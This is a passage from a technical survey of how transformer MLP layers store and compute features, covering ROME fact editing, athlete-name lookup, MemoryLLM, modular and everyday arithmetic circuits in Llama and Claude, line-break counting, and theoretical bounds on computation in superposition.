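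Meng and colleagues tested the method by inserting false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. The first two columns of results show how often the model preferred the new answer to the true one. The last column shows how often it still preferred the true answer for similar subjects that the edit should not affect.

| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
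| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Editing a few selected neurons had little effect, while changing the response to a pattern of activations across the whole layer worked well. This suggests that the pattern identifies the subject better than any one neuron does. But the comparison is somewhat unfair, because the knowledge-neuron method was developed for BERT, a different kind of transformer.

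A successful edit shows that a layer can store a fact, but not that it stored the original fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared causal tracing results with edit success for 652 facts in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best in the layers where tracing measures the largest effect. However, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in ROME's success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this only to 94.8%. Edits had average scores above 96% at every layer tested except the last. With other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variance.

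Their tentative explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". Since every layer adds to the same residual stream, a large enough addition at one layer can outweigh what the others contribute. They still think tracing gives useful information about where the model carries a fact, which is a different question from where to edit it. Some later work skips tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026), for example, applies ROME to moral judgements using the default layer in an editing software package.

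It's also debatable whether these edits change knowledge. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) calls it an ambitious claim that MLP layers store knowledge and not only simple patterns. On the sceptical view, edits mostly change which words follow which. Meng and colleagues report a limitation that fits this view. Editing how the model describes a landmark does not change which landmark it names when given the description, so each direction needs its own edit. A person who learned that the Space Needle was in Paris would also know that Paris had the Space Needle.

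### How many facts a matrix can hold

The linear-memory view makes it possible to estimate capacity. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) describes a simple case in which a single matrix replaces the MLP layer and stores which tokens tend to follow each token. In general, such a matrix stores pairs of keys and values as W = Σ_i v_i·k_iᵀ. If the keys have length one, reading out the j-th fact gives

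W·k_j = v_j + Σ_{i≠j} (k_i·k_j)·v_i

The second term is interference from the other facts. It is zero if the keys are perpendicular, but then n dimensions allow only n facts. With random keys and values, the matrix can hold many more if the right value only has to score higher than the others.

Suppose the keys and values each have 1,000 dimensions and the matrix stores 10,000 facts. Two random vectors of length one typically overlap by about 0.03. The interference from the other 9,999 facts adds up to a vector about three times as long as the right value. But this vector points in a random direction, so it typically changes each candidate's score by only about 0.1, while the right answer scores about 1. The right answer therefore almost always has the highest score. With N facts and n dimensions, the error in each score grows as √N/n, so the number of facts can grow roughly in proportion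 to n², the number of entries in the matrix, apart from a logarithmic factor.

The estimate assumes that the model picks the best-scoring answer at the end and that the keys are unrelated. However, a neuron in the next layer may read along a direction that the interference also affects. For W_out, the keys are activation vectors, so the read weights and the nonlinearity can help to separate them. This separation is necessary for names that share a word, for example.

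### Names of several tokens

Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied how a language model gets from an athlete's name to their sport in a series of posts called *Fact Finding*. They looked at three sports and athletes with two-token names, and reduced the relevant part of the model to MLP layers 2 to 6, which gave the right sport 86% of the time. The input to these layers is the sum of a vector for the first name and a vector for the surname.

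A linear readout of this sum cannot treat a full name as a unit. Let m, j, t and d be the vectors for "Michael", "Jordan", "Tim" and "Duncan". For any readout r,

r·(m + j) + r·(t + d) = r·(m + d) + r·(t + j)

If the readout scores both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan above some threshold for basketball, it must also score at least one of Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan above that threshold. To avoid this, the model has to compute an AND of the first and last names.

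One AND neuron per athlete would be enough, but the team tested a version that needs fewer neurons. In this version, which could fit in one layer, each neuron detects several athletes and adds all the facts the model has learned about them. A neuron for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would detect (Michael or Tim) and (Jordan or Duncan), so it would also fire on Tim Jordan. Since every athlete would activate a different set of neurons, such errors could average out.

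The results contradicted this hypothesis. Ablating the connections between the five layers clearly harmed the model's predictions, especially for connections from layer 2, so later layers seem to use what earlier ones compute. The team also ablated neurons one at a time for nine facts about Michael Jordan. If the neurons simply detected his name, the same ones should have mattered for every fact, but the correlations were very low. Finally, the team measured how much of the AND the last neurons in the chain computed themselves. They used the quantity

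(both names) − (first name only) − (surname only) + (neither)

where each term is the neuron's average activation in that case. This is 1 for an ideal AND, 0 for a linear function and −1 for an OR. The nonlinearities of the neurons that directly affected the answer accounted for a median of only 23% of the total effect. The rest was apparently in their inputs already.

The other hypothesis was "hash and lookup". In programming, a hash function scrambles its input so that similar inputs get unrelated outputs. Early MLP layers would similarly give each full name a direction nearly perpendicular to those of other names, even names that share a word with it. A later neuron could then use the sum of the directions for all baseball players as its key, without also matching names that combine one player's first name with another's surname. The hashing step would create a new feature for each full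 name. It would not require any knowledge about athletes, and a layer with random weights could do some of it.

The strict version of this hypothesis also failed. It implies that no linear readout should recover the sport until the lookup begins. But a readout trained on some names and tested on others already got 50% right from the summed input, where guessing would give 33%, probably because some names contain distinctive tokens. Accuracy then rose fairly smoothly through the layers, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5. The early layers also produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown ones, which a pure hash would not do.

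The team found better evidence that the layers separate names that share a word. In a linear layer, the average output for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would equal the average for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. The team measured the distance between these two averages on a scale where 0 means equal and 1 means as far apart as if the second pair were unrelated names. The trained layers scored about 0.6–0.7, and layers with randomly shuffled weights scored 0.2–0.4. Training therefore made the layers better at breaking the linear structure, though this doesn't establish that hashing was their only role.

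One neuron in layer 5 seems to take part in the lookup. In a random pairing of a baseball player with another athlete, its activation is higher for the baseball player 89% of the time. Replacing its activation with the average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. Its read and write vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.46, so it partly strengthens information already present. However, it still distinguished baseball players quite well after the team removed its write direction and two baseball-related output directions from its input. On Wikipedia text, it also fired on "External" in "External links".

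The team thinks a looser version may be right, in which early layers mostly separate the names but also add some information about the sport. They admit this version is extremely hard to falsify, and that they mostly failed to work out the full algorithm.

### What the account leaves out

The key-value account works best at the start of a computation, where a key matches a visible pattern in the text, and at the end, where a value directly favours certain words. In the athlete example, the important steps are in between. A direction for "Michael Jordan" need not favour any particular word, and the neurons that read it respond to a pattern that earlier layers constructed.

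If a later neuron has read vector r, its reading of an earlier layer's output is

r·MLP(x) = Σ_i a_i(x)·(r·w_i)

If a hundred active neurons each add 0.02 to a later neuron's input, their total contribution of 2 could be enough to activate it, even if none of their values resembles the feature it detects. Labels for the keys help to predict the activations a_i, and word lists describe how the values w_i affect the output. But the later neuron's input also depends on the overlaps r·w_i between those values and its input direction r, which neither the labels nor the word lists provide. To explain an intermediate feature, researchers have to find which values contribute to it, how much interference the other values add, and which later keys respond to the result.

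The inputs are also hard to interpret. Jaiswal and colleagues point out that a key deep in a model takes as input a mixture of earlier attention and MLP outputs, so researchers have to search through large amounts of text to find what it matches. Their alternative is to build a model in which every key has a simple input.

### MemoryLLM

In MemoryLLM, every MLP layer reads only the embedding of the current token, however deep the layer is:

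x_next = x + Attention(x) + MLP(x₀)

Here x₀ is the token's starting vector. Attention still reads the full residual stream, but no MLP layer reads the output of another layer. An MLP layer's output is therefore always the same for a given token, so a table with one entry per token can replace the layer after training. The model can keep this table in ordinary storage and load entries as needed, which leaves only about a third of the parameters in the processor's memory.

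This lets researchers list exactly what triggers each key. Jaiswal and colleagues computed the activations for all of the roughly 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary and found that similar tokens use similar sets of neurons. In the first layer, for example, they found clusters for punctuation, personal names and places.

The restriction makes predictions worse. A conventional model with 737 million parameters had a perplexity of 19.7 on web text, while MemoryLLM, with the same total number of parameters and the same training data, had 22.1. But MemoryLLM needs only 245 million of its parameters in memory, and it did better than a conventional model with 265 million parameters, which had a perplexity of 23.2.

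Jaiswal and colleagues halved the outputs of the MLP layers in a model with about a billion parameters. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 52% to 32%, but accuracy on PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning, fell only from 70% to 68%. They conclude that the layers matter more for recall than for reasoning. Some of their other evidence is weak. On Winogrande, a reasoning test with two possible answers, the intact model scored only 52%. Guessing would score about 50%, so there was almost no room for accuracy to fall. They also count LAMBADA as a recall task, although it involves predicting the last word of a passage and depends heavily on context.

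MemoryLLM's MLP layers cannot compute the AND of "Michael" and "Jordan", because at the position of "Jordan" they receive only "Jordan". Attention would have to combine the two through the nonlinear computation of its weights. A variant called Flex-MemoryLLM moves some of the MLP parameters into a part that takes the residual stream as input. A model with about a billion parameters performed nearly as well as a conventional model of the same size when three-eighths of its MLP parameters were moved. If the added part is linear, as Jaiswal and colleagues describe it, attention still does nearly all the nonlinear combining of information from different words in this model, and a conventional MLP layer may be less essential for that than its usual role suggests.

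## Groups of neurons that compute: addition and counting in trained models

The most complete explanations of how groups of neurons build a feature come from studies of arithmetic, where researchers know the correct result for every input.

### Adding on a circle

A small transformer can learn to add two numbers modulo 59, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 59. For example, 50 + 20 is 70, which leaves 11. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studied a one-layer model that does this with 512 ReLU neurons. The model learned to answer every pair of numbers correctly after training on 80% of them. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues had identified the features going into and out of the MLP layer of a similar model, but had not explained how the layer turns the input features into the output features.

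The model represents each number as several angles. At frequency k, the number a has an angle of k·a steps, where 59 steps make a full turn. The embedding of a contains the cosine and sine of this angle, cos(ka) and sin(ka). Adding 59 to a number changes its angle by k full turns, so a + b has the same angle as its remainder. The model therefore needs

cos(k(a + b)) = cos(ka)·cos(kb) − sin(ka)·sin(kb)

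and a similar formula for the sine. No linear map can compute these products. Once the layer has produced the cosine and sine of the sum, a linear readout can give each possible answer c the score cos(k(a + b − c)), which is highest for the correct answer. The main model in the study adds up these scores for four frequencies, 12, 18, 21 and 22, which makes the correct answer stand out from the others.

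Attention is fixed in this model, and it gives the MLP layer the average of the two numbers' vectors:

½·(cos(ka) + cos(kb)) = cos(k(a − b)/2)·cos(k(a + b)/2)

½·(sin(ka) + sin(kb)) = cos(k(a − b)/2)·sin(k(a + b)/2)

The average points halfway between the two angles, and it is shorter the further apart they are. The MLP layer has to double the average's angle. If the factor cos(k(a − b)/2) is negative, the average points the opposite way, but doubling turns this half turn into a full turn, so the result is the same.

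A group of ReLU neurons can double the angle if each neuron's write direction has twice the angle of its read direction. At frequency 12, the number 50 has an angle of 61.0° and 20 has an angle of 24.4°. Their average has length 0.95 and an angle of 42.7°. Suppose five neurons have read directions spaced evenly around the circle:

| Read direction | Reading | Activation | Write direction |
|---|---|---|---|
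| 0° | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0° |
| 72° | 0.83 | 0.83 | 144° |
| 144° | −0.19 | 0 | 288° |
| 216° | −0.94 | 0 | 72° |
| 288° | −0.40 | 0 | 216° |

Only two neurons are active. One writes a vector of length 0.70 at 0°, and the other writes a vector of length 0.83 at 144°. Neither points toward 11, the correct answer, which is at 85.4°, but their sum points to 86.7°. The 59 possible answers are 6.1° apart on the circle, so 11 is the closest answer and gets the highest score.

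This works because applying a ReLU to a cosine wave produces a mixture of waves, one of which has twice the original frequency. The write directions pick out that wave, and the others mostly cancel when the neurons' outputs add up. With more and more evenly spaced neurons, the sum approaches an integral in which the cancellation is exact:

∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ))·cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔·cos(k(a + b − c))

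Yip and colleagues describe the MLP layer as doing numerical integration, with each neuron supplying one rectangle of the area under a curve. The integral runs over a full circle of phases φ. A neuron's phase sets its read direction, and twice the phase sets its write direction.

### How well the trained weights fit

In the main model, the weights fit this description closely. For most neurons, a single frequency explains more than 96% of the variance in the reading and more than 98% in the output weights. The write phase is almost exactly twice the read phase, and the phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle. The sum over the model's neurons differs from the exact integral by 3–5%. Yip and colleagues also derived a limit on this error without running the model on every input. That limit is much looser, at 48–70%, because they could not fully account for how the errors of different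 neurons cancel.

The fit varies between training runs. Yip and colleagues trained 151 models from different random starting points. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and its output. Of those 100, 78 clearly doubled the phase at every important frequency, and 54 passed a test for evenly spread phases.

When the angles of the two numbers are nearly opposite, their average is close to zero and the neurons receive almost no signal. At frequency 12, for example, the average for 40 and 13 has a length of only 0.03. At frequency 18 the length is 0.73, so other frequencies can help. Most neurons also have a weaker component at twice their main frequency. There, the average already has the angle k(a + b) and is multiplied by cos(k(a − b)), which is close to −1 when the main signal disappears. The neurons reverse the sign, so this component supports the correct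 answer most strongly when the main signal disappears. The x/2 term in ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2 passes the component through the layer without doubling its angle.

This correction makes the model's scores look as if it had used a different method. The "pizza" algorithm uses averaging followed by doubling, while the "clock" algorithm multiplies the two inputs directly. The neurons mostly carry out the pizza algorithm, but a formula for the clock algorithm explains 98% of the variance in the scores, compared with 86% for a pizza formula.

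Other arrangements of neurons can also compute the sum. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that each neuron can read the two numbers at different random phases, as long as its write phase is the sum of those two phases. The probability of a correct answer then approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) constructs a network that rewrites the products as differences of squares and approximates each square with eight ReLU neurons. Researchers therefore can't tell from correct answers which arrangement a model has learned, and have to examine its weights.

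### Twenty-eight neurons in Llama

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a similar computation in Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose language model with gated neurons. They gave it sums of numbers from 1 to 100 and questions such as which month is six months after August. For the August question, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers turn 14 into February, although the model represents months as a circle and so could have added modulo 12.

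To find where this happens, they searched the residual stream for small sets of directions that carry the starting month, the number of months to add or the result. They tested each set by copying the residual stream's component along those directions from one prompt into another and checking whether the answer changed as expected. At the last token, copying the starting month worked almost every time just before the MLP of layer 18, but about 80 percentage points less often just after it. Copying the result worked reliably only after layer 18. Weekdays, hours and ordinary addition showed a similar pattern, which suggested that this MLP combines the two inputs in all four tasks.

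They then looked for neurons in layer 18 that write along the result directions. They kept those for which the part of the write vector along these directions was more than 0.4 times as long as the whole vector. This gave 28 neurons for addition, about 0.2% of the layer. Setting these 28 to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in the layer to zero instead reduced it only to 86%. Most of the new errors were on sums of two large numbers, so the cutoff may have missed some neurons that help with those. The 28 neurons account for most of what layer 18 contributes to addition, but both tests left intact the earlier layers that prepare its input and the later layers that use its output.

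Each neuron's activation repeats as the sum increases, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. The neuron writes to a plane in which an angle represents the sum modulo that period. For 18 + 4 = 22, the correct angle in the period-10 plane is 72°, or two tenths of a turn, because 22 is 2 more than a multiple of 10. The correct angle is 144° for period 5 and 36° for period 20. As in the modular addition model, the neurons with a given period write in different directions, and their combined output points to approximately the right angle.

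Period 100 alone could in theory distinguish all sums below 100, but it places 21 and 22 only 3.6° apart, while period 2 places them 180° apart. When Feucht and colleagues set the two period-2 neurons to zero, probability moved from the correct answer to its neighbours, which have the opposite parity.

Gated neurons can compute products like cos(ka)·cos(kb) more directly than ReLU neurons. On the questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons read one number with the gate vector and the other with the up vector. In one of them, the gate reading is high when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the up reading is high when the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of five. Feucht and colleagues suggest that this lets the model use the gated neurons' multiplication. In ordinary addition, however, both vectors respond to both numbers in all 28 neurons,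 so the neurons can't simply be multiplying one number's feature by the other's.

### One adder for numbers, months and hours

By the same cutoff, 16 neurons were important for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All but one were among the 28 addition neurons. Copying the result directions from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months usually made the model answer "February". Copying them the other way, from "six months after August" into an addition problem, often made it answer 14, or sometimes 114. Over 60% of the interventions from months to addition gave the expected number, counting answers exactly 100 too high as correct.

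The same method can show where a wrong answer comes from. The model fails on some questions, such as which month is twenty months after October. When Feucht and colleagues copied the result directions from such questions into addition problems, the model gave the correct sum (30 for the October question) in 63% of cases. In those cases, layer 18 had added correctly, and the error arose later, when the model converted the sum into a month.

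Changing the periodic features directly also affects the answer. Linear readouts trained only on addition identified directions that could steer answers about months, weekdays and hours to other values. But this worked only when the features were made ten times as strong as normal, which suggests that later layers also depend on other information. Feucht and colleagues did not study how those layers turn 14 into February, and they examined only one model.

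### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, described arithmetic in Llama-3-8B and three other models quite differently. They ran prompts such as "226 − 68 =", replaced one neuron's activation with its value from another problem and measured how much the answer changed. In each of the last 16 layers of Llama-3-8B, the 200 most important neurons for an operation, about 1.5% of the layer, were enough to preserve most of the model's performance on that operation.

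Many of these neurons follow simple rules. For example, one in layer 24 fires on subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of those numbers. Others fire when the first number is even, or when the result leaves a certain remainder when divided by a particular number. Nikankin and colleagues wrote a program that compares the prompts that activate a neuron with the prompts that fit each rule. It assigned at least one rule to 91% of the important neurons. They concluded that the model combines many partly reliable rules, a "bag of heuristics", rather than using a general algorithm or memorising the answer to each problem.

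They tested this by ablating all the neurons assigned to one rule. On problems that fit the rule, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%, a larger drop than on other problems. Having several rules support each answer would explain the remaining accuracy. They also expected the model to fail on problems covered by too few rules, but the problems it got wrong had more matching neurons, on average, than those it got right. However, these neurons added slightly less to the correct answer's score when the model failed.

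If the rules concern numbers, the same neurons should work whatever format the problem is in. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested this in three Llama models, using symbols, word problems and Python code. They identified the important neurons for each format and kept those common to all three formats. In the late layers, ablating these shared neurons severely damaged arithmetic, while ablating the same number of random neurons had little effect.

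Llama-3-8B solved some problems in one format but not in another. Copying the activations of about 50 shared neurons per layer from the successful run into the failed run corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. However, the successful run had already computed the answer, so these activations may just have carried it over. On average, only 30.6% of the shared neurons matched exactly the same types of rule in all three formats, and even for addition the figure was 53.9%. A rule that fits a neuron's activity in one format may therefore not fully describe what the neuron does.

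### Lookup tables in Claude

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku through a replacement model, which has sparse trained features in place of the MLP neurons. They found two main paths for computing 36 + 59. One works on the last digits. A feature fires when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it activates features for sums ending in 5. The other path estimates that the sum is around 92. Later features combine the two results into 95. Ameisen and colleagues use the term "lookup-table features" for features that respond to particular pairs of inputs, such as the one for 6 and 9.

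Researchers tested the paths by reversing the activations of groups of features in the original model. Reversing the features for a final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 in the last digit while keeping the same estimate of the sum's size. This is good evidence that the paths are partly separate. But reversing the features for a final 9 gave 91, not the 92 that the same reasoning predicts.

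The replacement model needs lookup-table features for the same reason that a linear readout can't single out Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan. A feature that thresholds one linear reading and fires on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also fire on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so it can't detect "the sum is 5" in one step.

The argument doesn't apply to gated neurons, which can compute XOR and so fire on two combinations without firing on either of the swapped ones. It also doesn't apply to the combined output of many neurons, since the modular addition model computes a general sum in a single MLP layer. A replacement model may therefore need a lookup table where the original model has a few neurons that multiply.

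### Where the accounts agree and differ

Many of the differences between these accounts are in the details. Nikankin and colleagues would say that a neuron that fires when a sum ends in 2 follows a rule about remainders, while Feucht and colleagues could place it in the period-10 group. A neuron with period 100 can look like a detector for a range of values, because its activation rises and falls only once between 0 and 100. Ameisen and colleagues say that their findings broadly agree with the bag of heuristics, which also has some rules about size and others about remainders. The accounts also cover different layers. The neuron for results between 150 and 180 is in layer 24, so it may only need to read a result that earlier layers have already computed.

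The bag-of-heuristics and circle accounts conflict on how the neurons work together. In the first, each rule adds a little to the scores of the answers it fits. In the second, a neuron's output may make sense only in combination with the outputs of others. For example, in the modular addition model, an active neuron lowers the correct answer's score if its read direction is more than 45° from the input, because its write direction is then more than 90° from the answer. A list of the answers each neuron promotes would not show how such neurons cancel each other's errors.

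For addition, the 28 neurons look more like one organised mechanism than a collection of unrelated rules. They form groups by period, the neurons in each group combine to give one angle, and the model uses them for months as well as numbers. Nikankin and colleagues regard periodic features as only part of the mechanism for arithmetic. That may be right for subtraction, multiplication and division, which Feucht and colleagues did not study.

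### Counting characters to break a line

Numbers can also lie along a curve that isn't a circle. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it must compute how many characters the line already contains, how many more will fit and whether the next word is too long. In one example, the limit is 50 characters, the line already has 42, and the next word is "aluminum". The word needs ten characters with its space and full stop, but only eight remain, so the model starts a new line.

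Gurnee and colleagues used a sparse dictionary of 10 million features, similar to an SAE but covering several layers, and found ten features for the number of characters so far in the line. Each responds to a range of counts, such as 35–55, and the ranges get wider as the counts increase. Two or three features are active at a time, and their relative strengths give a more precise count. Together the ten features trace a curve through the average vectors for counts from 1 to 150. Six dimensions capture 95% of the variation in these averages. Replacing the six-dimensional part of the vector with its average for another count changed the model's prediction of whether to start a new line.

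Representing the count along a single direction would be less practical, because the vector for 150 would have to be far longer than the vector for 1 to keep neighbouring counts distinguishable. A separate dimension for each count would use 150 dimensions. The curve is a compromise that keeps the vectors at similar lengths and neighbouring counts far enough apart, but it causes some interference between more distant counts.

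The count comes mostly from attention, whose outputs affect it about four times as much as the MLP outputs do, so Gurnee and colleagues left the MLP layers out of that part of their analysis. In the first layer, the outputs of each important attention head lie close to a straight line, and the sum of these outputs forms a curve. Later heads compare the count with the width of earlier lines of text to estimate how many characters are left in the current line.

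The final decision is more like the conjunctions that MLP neurons compute. A feature near the end of the model fires when the next word is too long for the remaining space. Its two strongest inputs in the example are a feature for an approaching line end and one for "aluminum" as the next word. The model represents the remaining space and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a plane can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. A yes-or-no answer still requires a threshold, as the AND of two bits does, and the late feature supplies one. But this evidence comes from dictionary features, and Gurnee and colleagues did not trace the decision to individual MLP neurons.

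They call the use of many separate features for one curve a "complexity tax", because it makes an explanation more complicated than necessary. But they needed the features to find the curve. They had first tried linear readouts and interventions without them, and made little progress because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of the current position and the line width.

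## Computing more features than there are neurons

The groups of neurons in the arithmetic examples build only a few features at a time, such as the cosine and sine of an angle. A language model may need far more new features than it has neurons. A layer can compute them if each neuron contributes to many features. Researchers call this computation in superposition. Most of the theory concerns logical functions of features that are either 0 or 1, and most of the evidence that training produces such layers comes from very small networks.

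### Every pairwise AND from shared neurons

Hänni and colleagues study a task called universal AND, in which one layer of ReLU neurons has to make the AND of every pair of input features linearly readable. With a separate AND neuron for each pair, 1,000 features would need 499,500 neurons. In their construction, each neuron instead takes input from a random subset of the features, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1, so it fires whenever at least two features in its subset are on. To read the AND of a pair, you average the activations of all the neurons that have both features in their subsets.

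Suppose the layer has 10,000 neurons, and each neuron reads any given feature with probability 0.1. If each neuron reads about 100 features, it reads both features of about 5,000 pairs, and about 100 neurons read both features of any given pair. When both features of a pair are on, along with a third feature, each of those 100 neurons outputs at least 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. About ten of them also read the third feature and output 2, so the average is 1.1. When only one feature of the pair is on, along with the third feature, about 90 of the 100 neurons output 0 and ten output 1, so the average is 0.1.

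The interference grows as more of the other features come on:

| Other features on | Readout, both of the pair on | Readout, one on | Readout, neither on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.12 |

When ten other features are on, a pair with only one feature on gives a readout of 1.0, the same as a true AND gives when no other features are on. A later layer could subtract the average interference if the number of active features were fixed, but that number varies from input to input.

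The number of inactive features matters much less. With 10,000 features there would be about 50 million pairs, but each pair would still share about 100 of the 10,000 neurons, and the averages in the table would stay the same. There would be more unlucky cases, such as a pair that shares unusually few neurons, or a third feature that most of a pair's neurons happen to read. A wider layer makes these cases rarer.

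To cut the interference from 0.1 to 0.01 while keeping 100 shared neurons per pair, the connection probability has to fall to 0.01 and the number of neurons has to rise to a million. The width therefore grows as 1/ε², where ε is the allowed error. Hänni and colleagues prove that, for a fixed limit on the number of active features, a width proportional to log⁸(m)/ε² is enough to read every AND of m features to within ε. This bound describes growth in very large layers and doesn't give a useful size for a real one. Shi and colleagues point out that for a million features, the factor log⁸(m) alone is about 25 billion, using base-2 logarithms.

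The same design can compute ANDs of three features, with a bias of −2. In the example, only about ten neurons take input from all three features in any given triple, so the connections would have to be denser. Any logical function of a few features is a weighted sum of such ANDs, so one wide enough layer can make all such functions readable.

So far, each input feature has had its own dimension. In a transformer, the input features are probably already in superposition, and a neuron's input weights have to be the sum of the directions of all the features in its subset. If 1,000 features share 400 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.05. With 100 features in the subset, an active feature outside it then adds random noise of about 0.05·√100 = 0.5 to the neuron's input. Averaging over many neurons reduces this noise but requires a wider layer. Hänni and colleagues show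 that, for suitably chosen input directions, a width of about √m/ε² is enough, apart from logarithmic factors.

### Why deep circuits need error correction

Small errors become a problem when later layers build on them. Suppose every readout is 0.1 too high, so that features read as 1.1 when on and 0.1 when off. A perfect AND neuron in the next layer, ReLU(x + y − 1), then outputs 1.2 when both features are on and 0.2 when only one is. The error has doubled, even without new interference. After two more such layers the error is 0.8, so a feature that is off can have a readout closer to 1 than to 0.

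Two ReLU neurons can remove such an error from one feature. The function ReLU(2x − 0.5) − ReLU(2x − 1.5) is exactly 0 when x is below 0.25 and exactly 1 when x is above 0.75. But using two neurons for every feature would remove the advantage of superposition, so Hänni and colleagues design a correction layer that works while the features stay in superposition. Ignoring logarithmic factors, d neurons can correct about d^1.5 features if the interference starts out small.

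A network can imitate a many-step logical circuit by alternating correction layers with AND layers. If the circuit has m features at each step and at most s of them are on, the network needs a width of about m^(2/3)·s² and two layers per step. It may fail on a negligible fraction of inputs.

If language models compute in superposition, they should also correct errors. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this in six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They rotated the residual-stream vector slightly towards a chosen direction in an early layer, then measured how much the vector changed near the end of the model. Small rotations had little effect, as expected if the models correct errors. But this would also happen if a model resisted small changes equally in every direction, whereas error correction for computation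 in superposition has to treat feature directions differently from others. It should let a change along one feature direction through more easily than an equally large change along a mixture of two.

They measured this with an exponent that is 2 if no direction is special and higher if a mixture of directions has less effect than a change of the same size along one of them. To find likely feature directions, they compared matched prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The exponent was about 2.3 for these directions, about 2 for random directions, and in between for SAE directions, which they tested in one model. The difference is real but small, since with an exponent of 2.3, an equal mixture of two directions has to be only about 5% larger than a change along one of them to have the same effect. The measurement also covers all the layers in between, so it doesn't show whether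 the MLP layers do the correcting.

### Storing features takes fewer neurons than computing them

Because nearly perpendicular directions are so plentiful, the number of dimensions needed to store m′ sparse features grows only as log m′. But Adler and Shavit (2024) proved in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that, for certain families of tasks, a network needs at least about √(m′·log m′) neurons to compute m′ features. Equivalently, n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features. These bounds hold for networks with a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per weight.

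In one of these families, each task is an ordered list of m′ pairs of features, and the network has to output the AND of each pair. A single architecture must be able to carry out every task in the family, with its weights determining which one, so the weights need enough bits to distinguish all the possible lists. For example, an ordered list of a million ANDs, drawn from all the pairs of a million features, takes about 39 million bits to specify. With 8 bits per weight, a square weight matrix needs about 2,200 rows and columns to hold that many bits. The number of neurons needed grows as the square root of the number of bits because the number of weights grows as the square of the number of neurons.

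This counting argument holds for any nonlinearity. A version of it still applies if the network is wrong on a fixed fraction of the relevant inputs, as long as that fraction is below half. But it doesn't limit a network that has to perform only one particular task, because specifying the task takes no bits when there is only one possibility.

Adler and Shavit also construct networks that nearly reach the limit. These networks compute any list of m′ ANDs without error if at most two input features are active, using about √m′·log m′ neurons in each of a fixed number of layers. Allowing v active features multiplies the width by about v·2^v·log m, where m is the number of input features. For ten active features, v·2^v is about 10,000.

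Most of the reduction in neurons comes from assigning each AND a random set of neurons, called an output channel. Both inputs of the AND feed into every neuron in the set, and each neuron has a bias of −1. Suppose the AND of f₁ and f₂ uses neurons 1, 2 and 3, and the AND of f₃ and f₄ uses neurons 3, 4 and 5. If only f₁ and f₂ are on, neurons 1, 2 and 3 all output 1, so the readout for the first AND is 1. The readout for the second is ⅓, because neuron 3 belongs to both sets. If only f₁ and f₃ are on, only neuron 3 fires and both readouts are ⅓. A threshold at ½ gives the right answer in each case, and later layers apply one before passing the results on.

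Output channels work well when each feature takes part in few ANDs, at most about 32 if there are a million ANDs in total. A feature that takes part in many would activate too many channels, so Adler and Shavit give each such feature its own random set of neurons and use the overlaps between sets, as Hänni and colleagues do.

### Why the published widths are hard to compare

With superposed inputs, the universal AND construction has a width of √m for m features. There are about m²/2 pairs of features, so this width is roughly the fourth root of the number of ANDs. Adler and Shavit's lower bound is roughly the square root, but Shi and colleagues explain that the two results do not conflict because universal AND is one fixed task. Its random connections are the same whichever ANDs a later layer needs. The readouts select those ANDs, and Hänni and colleagues do not count the readout weights.

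The results also differ in other conditions. The widths below omit constant factors, and those in the second and third rows also omit logarithmic factors.

| Result | Task | Input features | Active features | Accuracy | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hänni and colleagues | All pairs of m features | One per dimension | Fixed limit | Within ε on every allowed input | log⁸(m)/ε² |
| Hänni and colleagues | All pairs of m features | In superposition | Fixed limit | Within ε on every allowed input | √m/ε² |
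| Hänni and colleagues | Deep circuit with m features per step | In superposition | At most s per step | Within ε on nearly all allowed inputs | m^(2/3)·s² |
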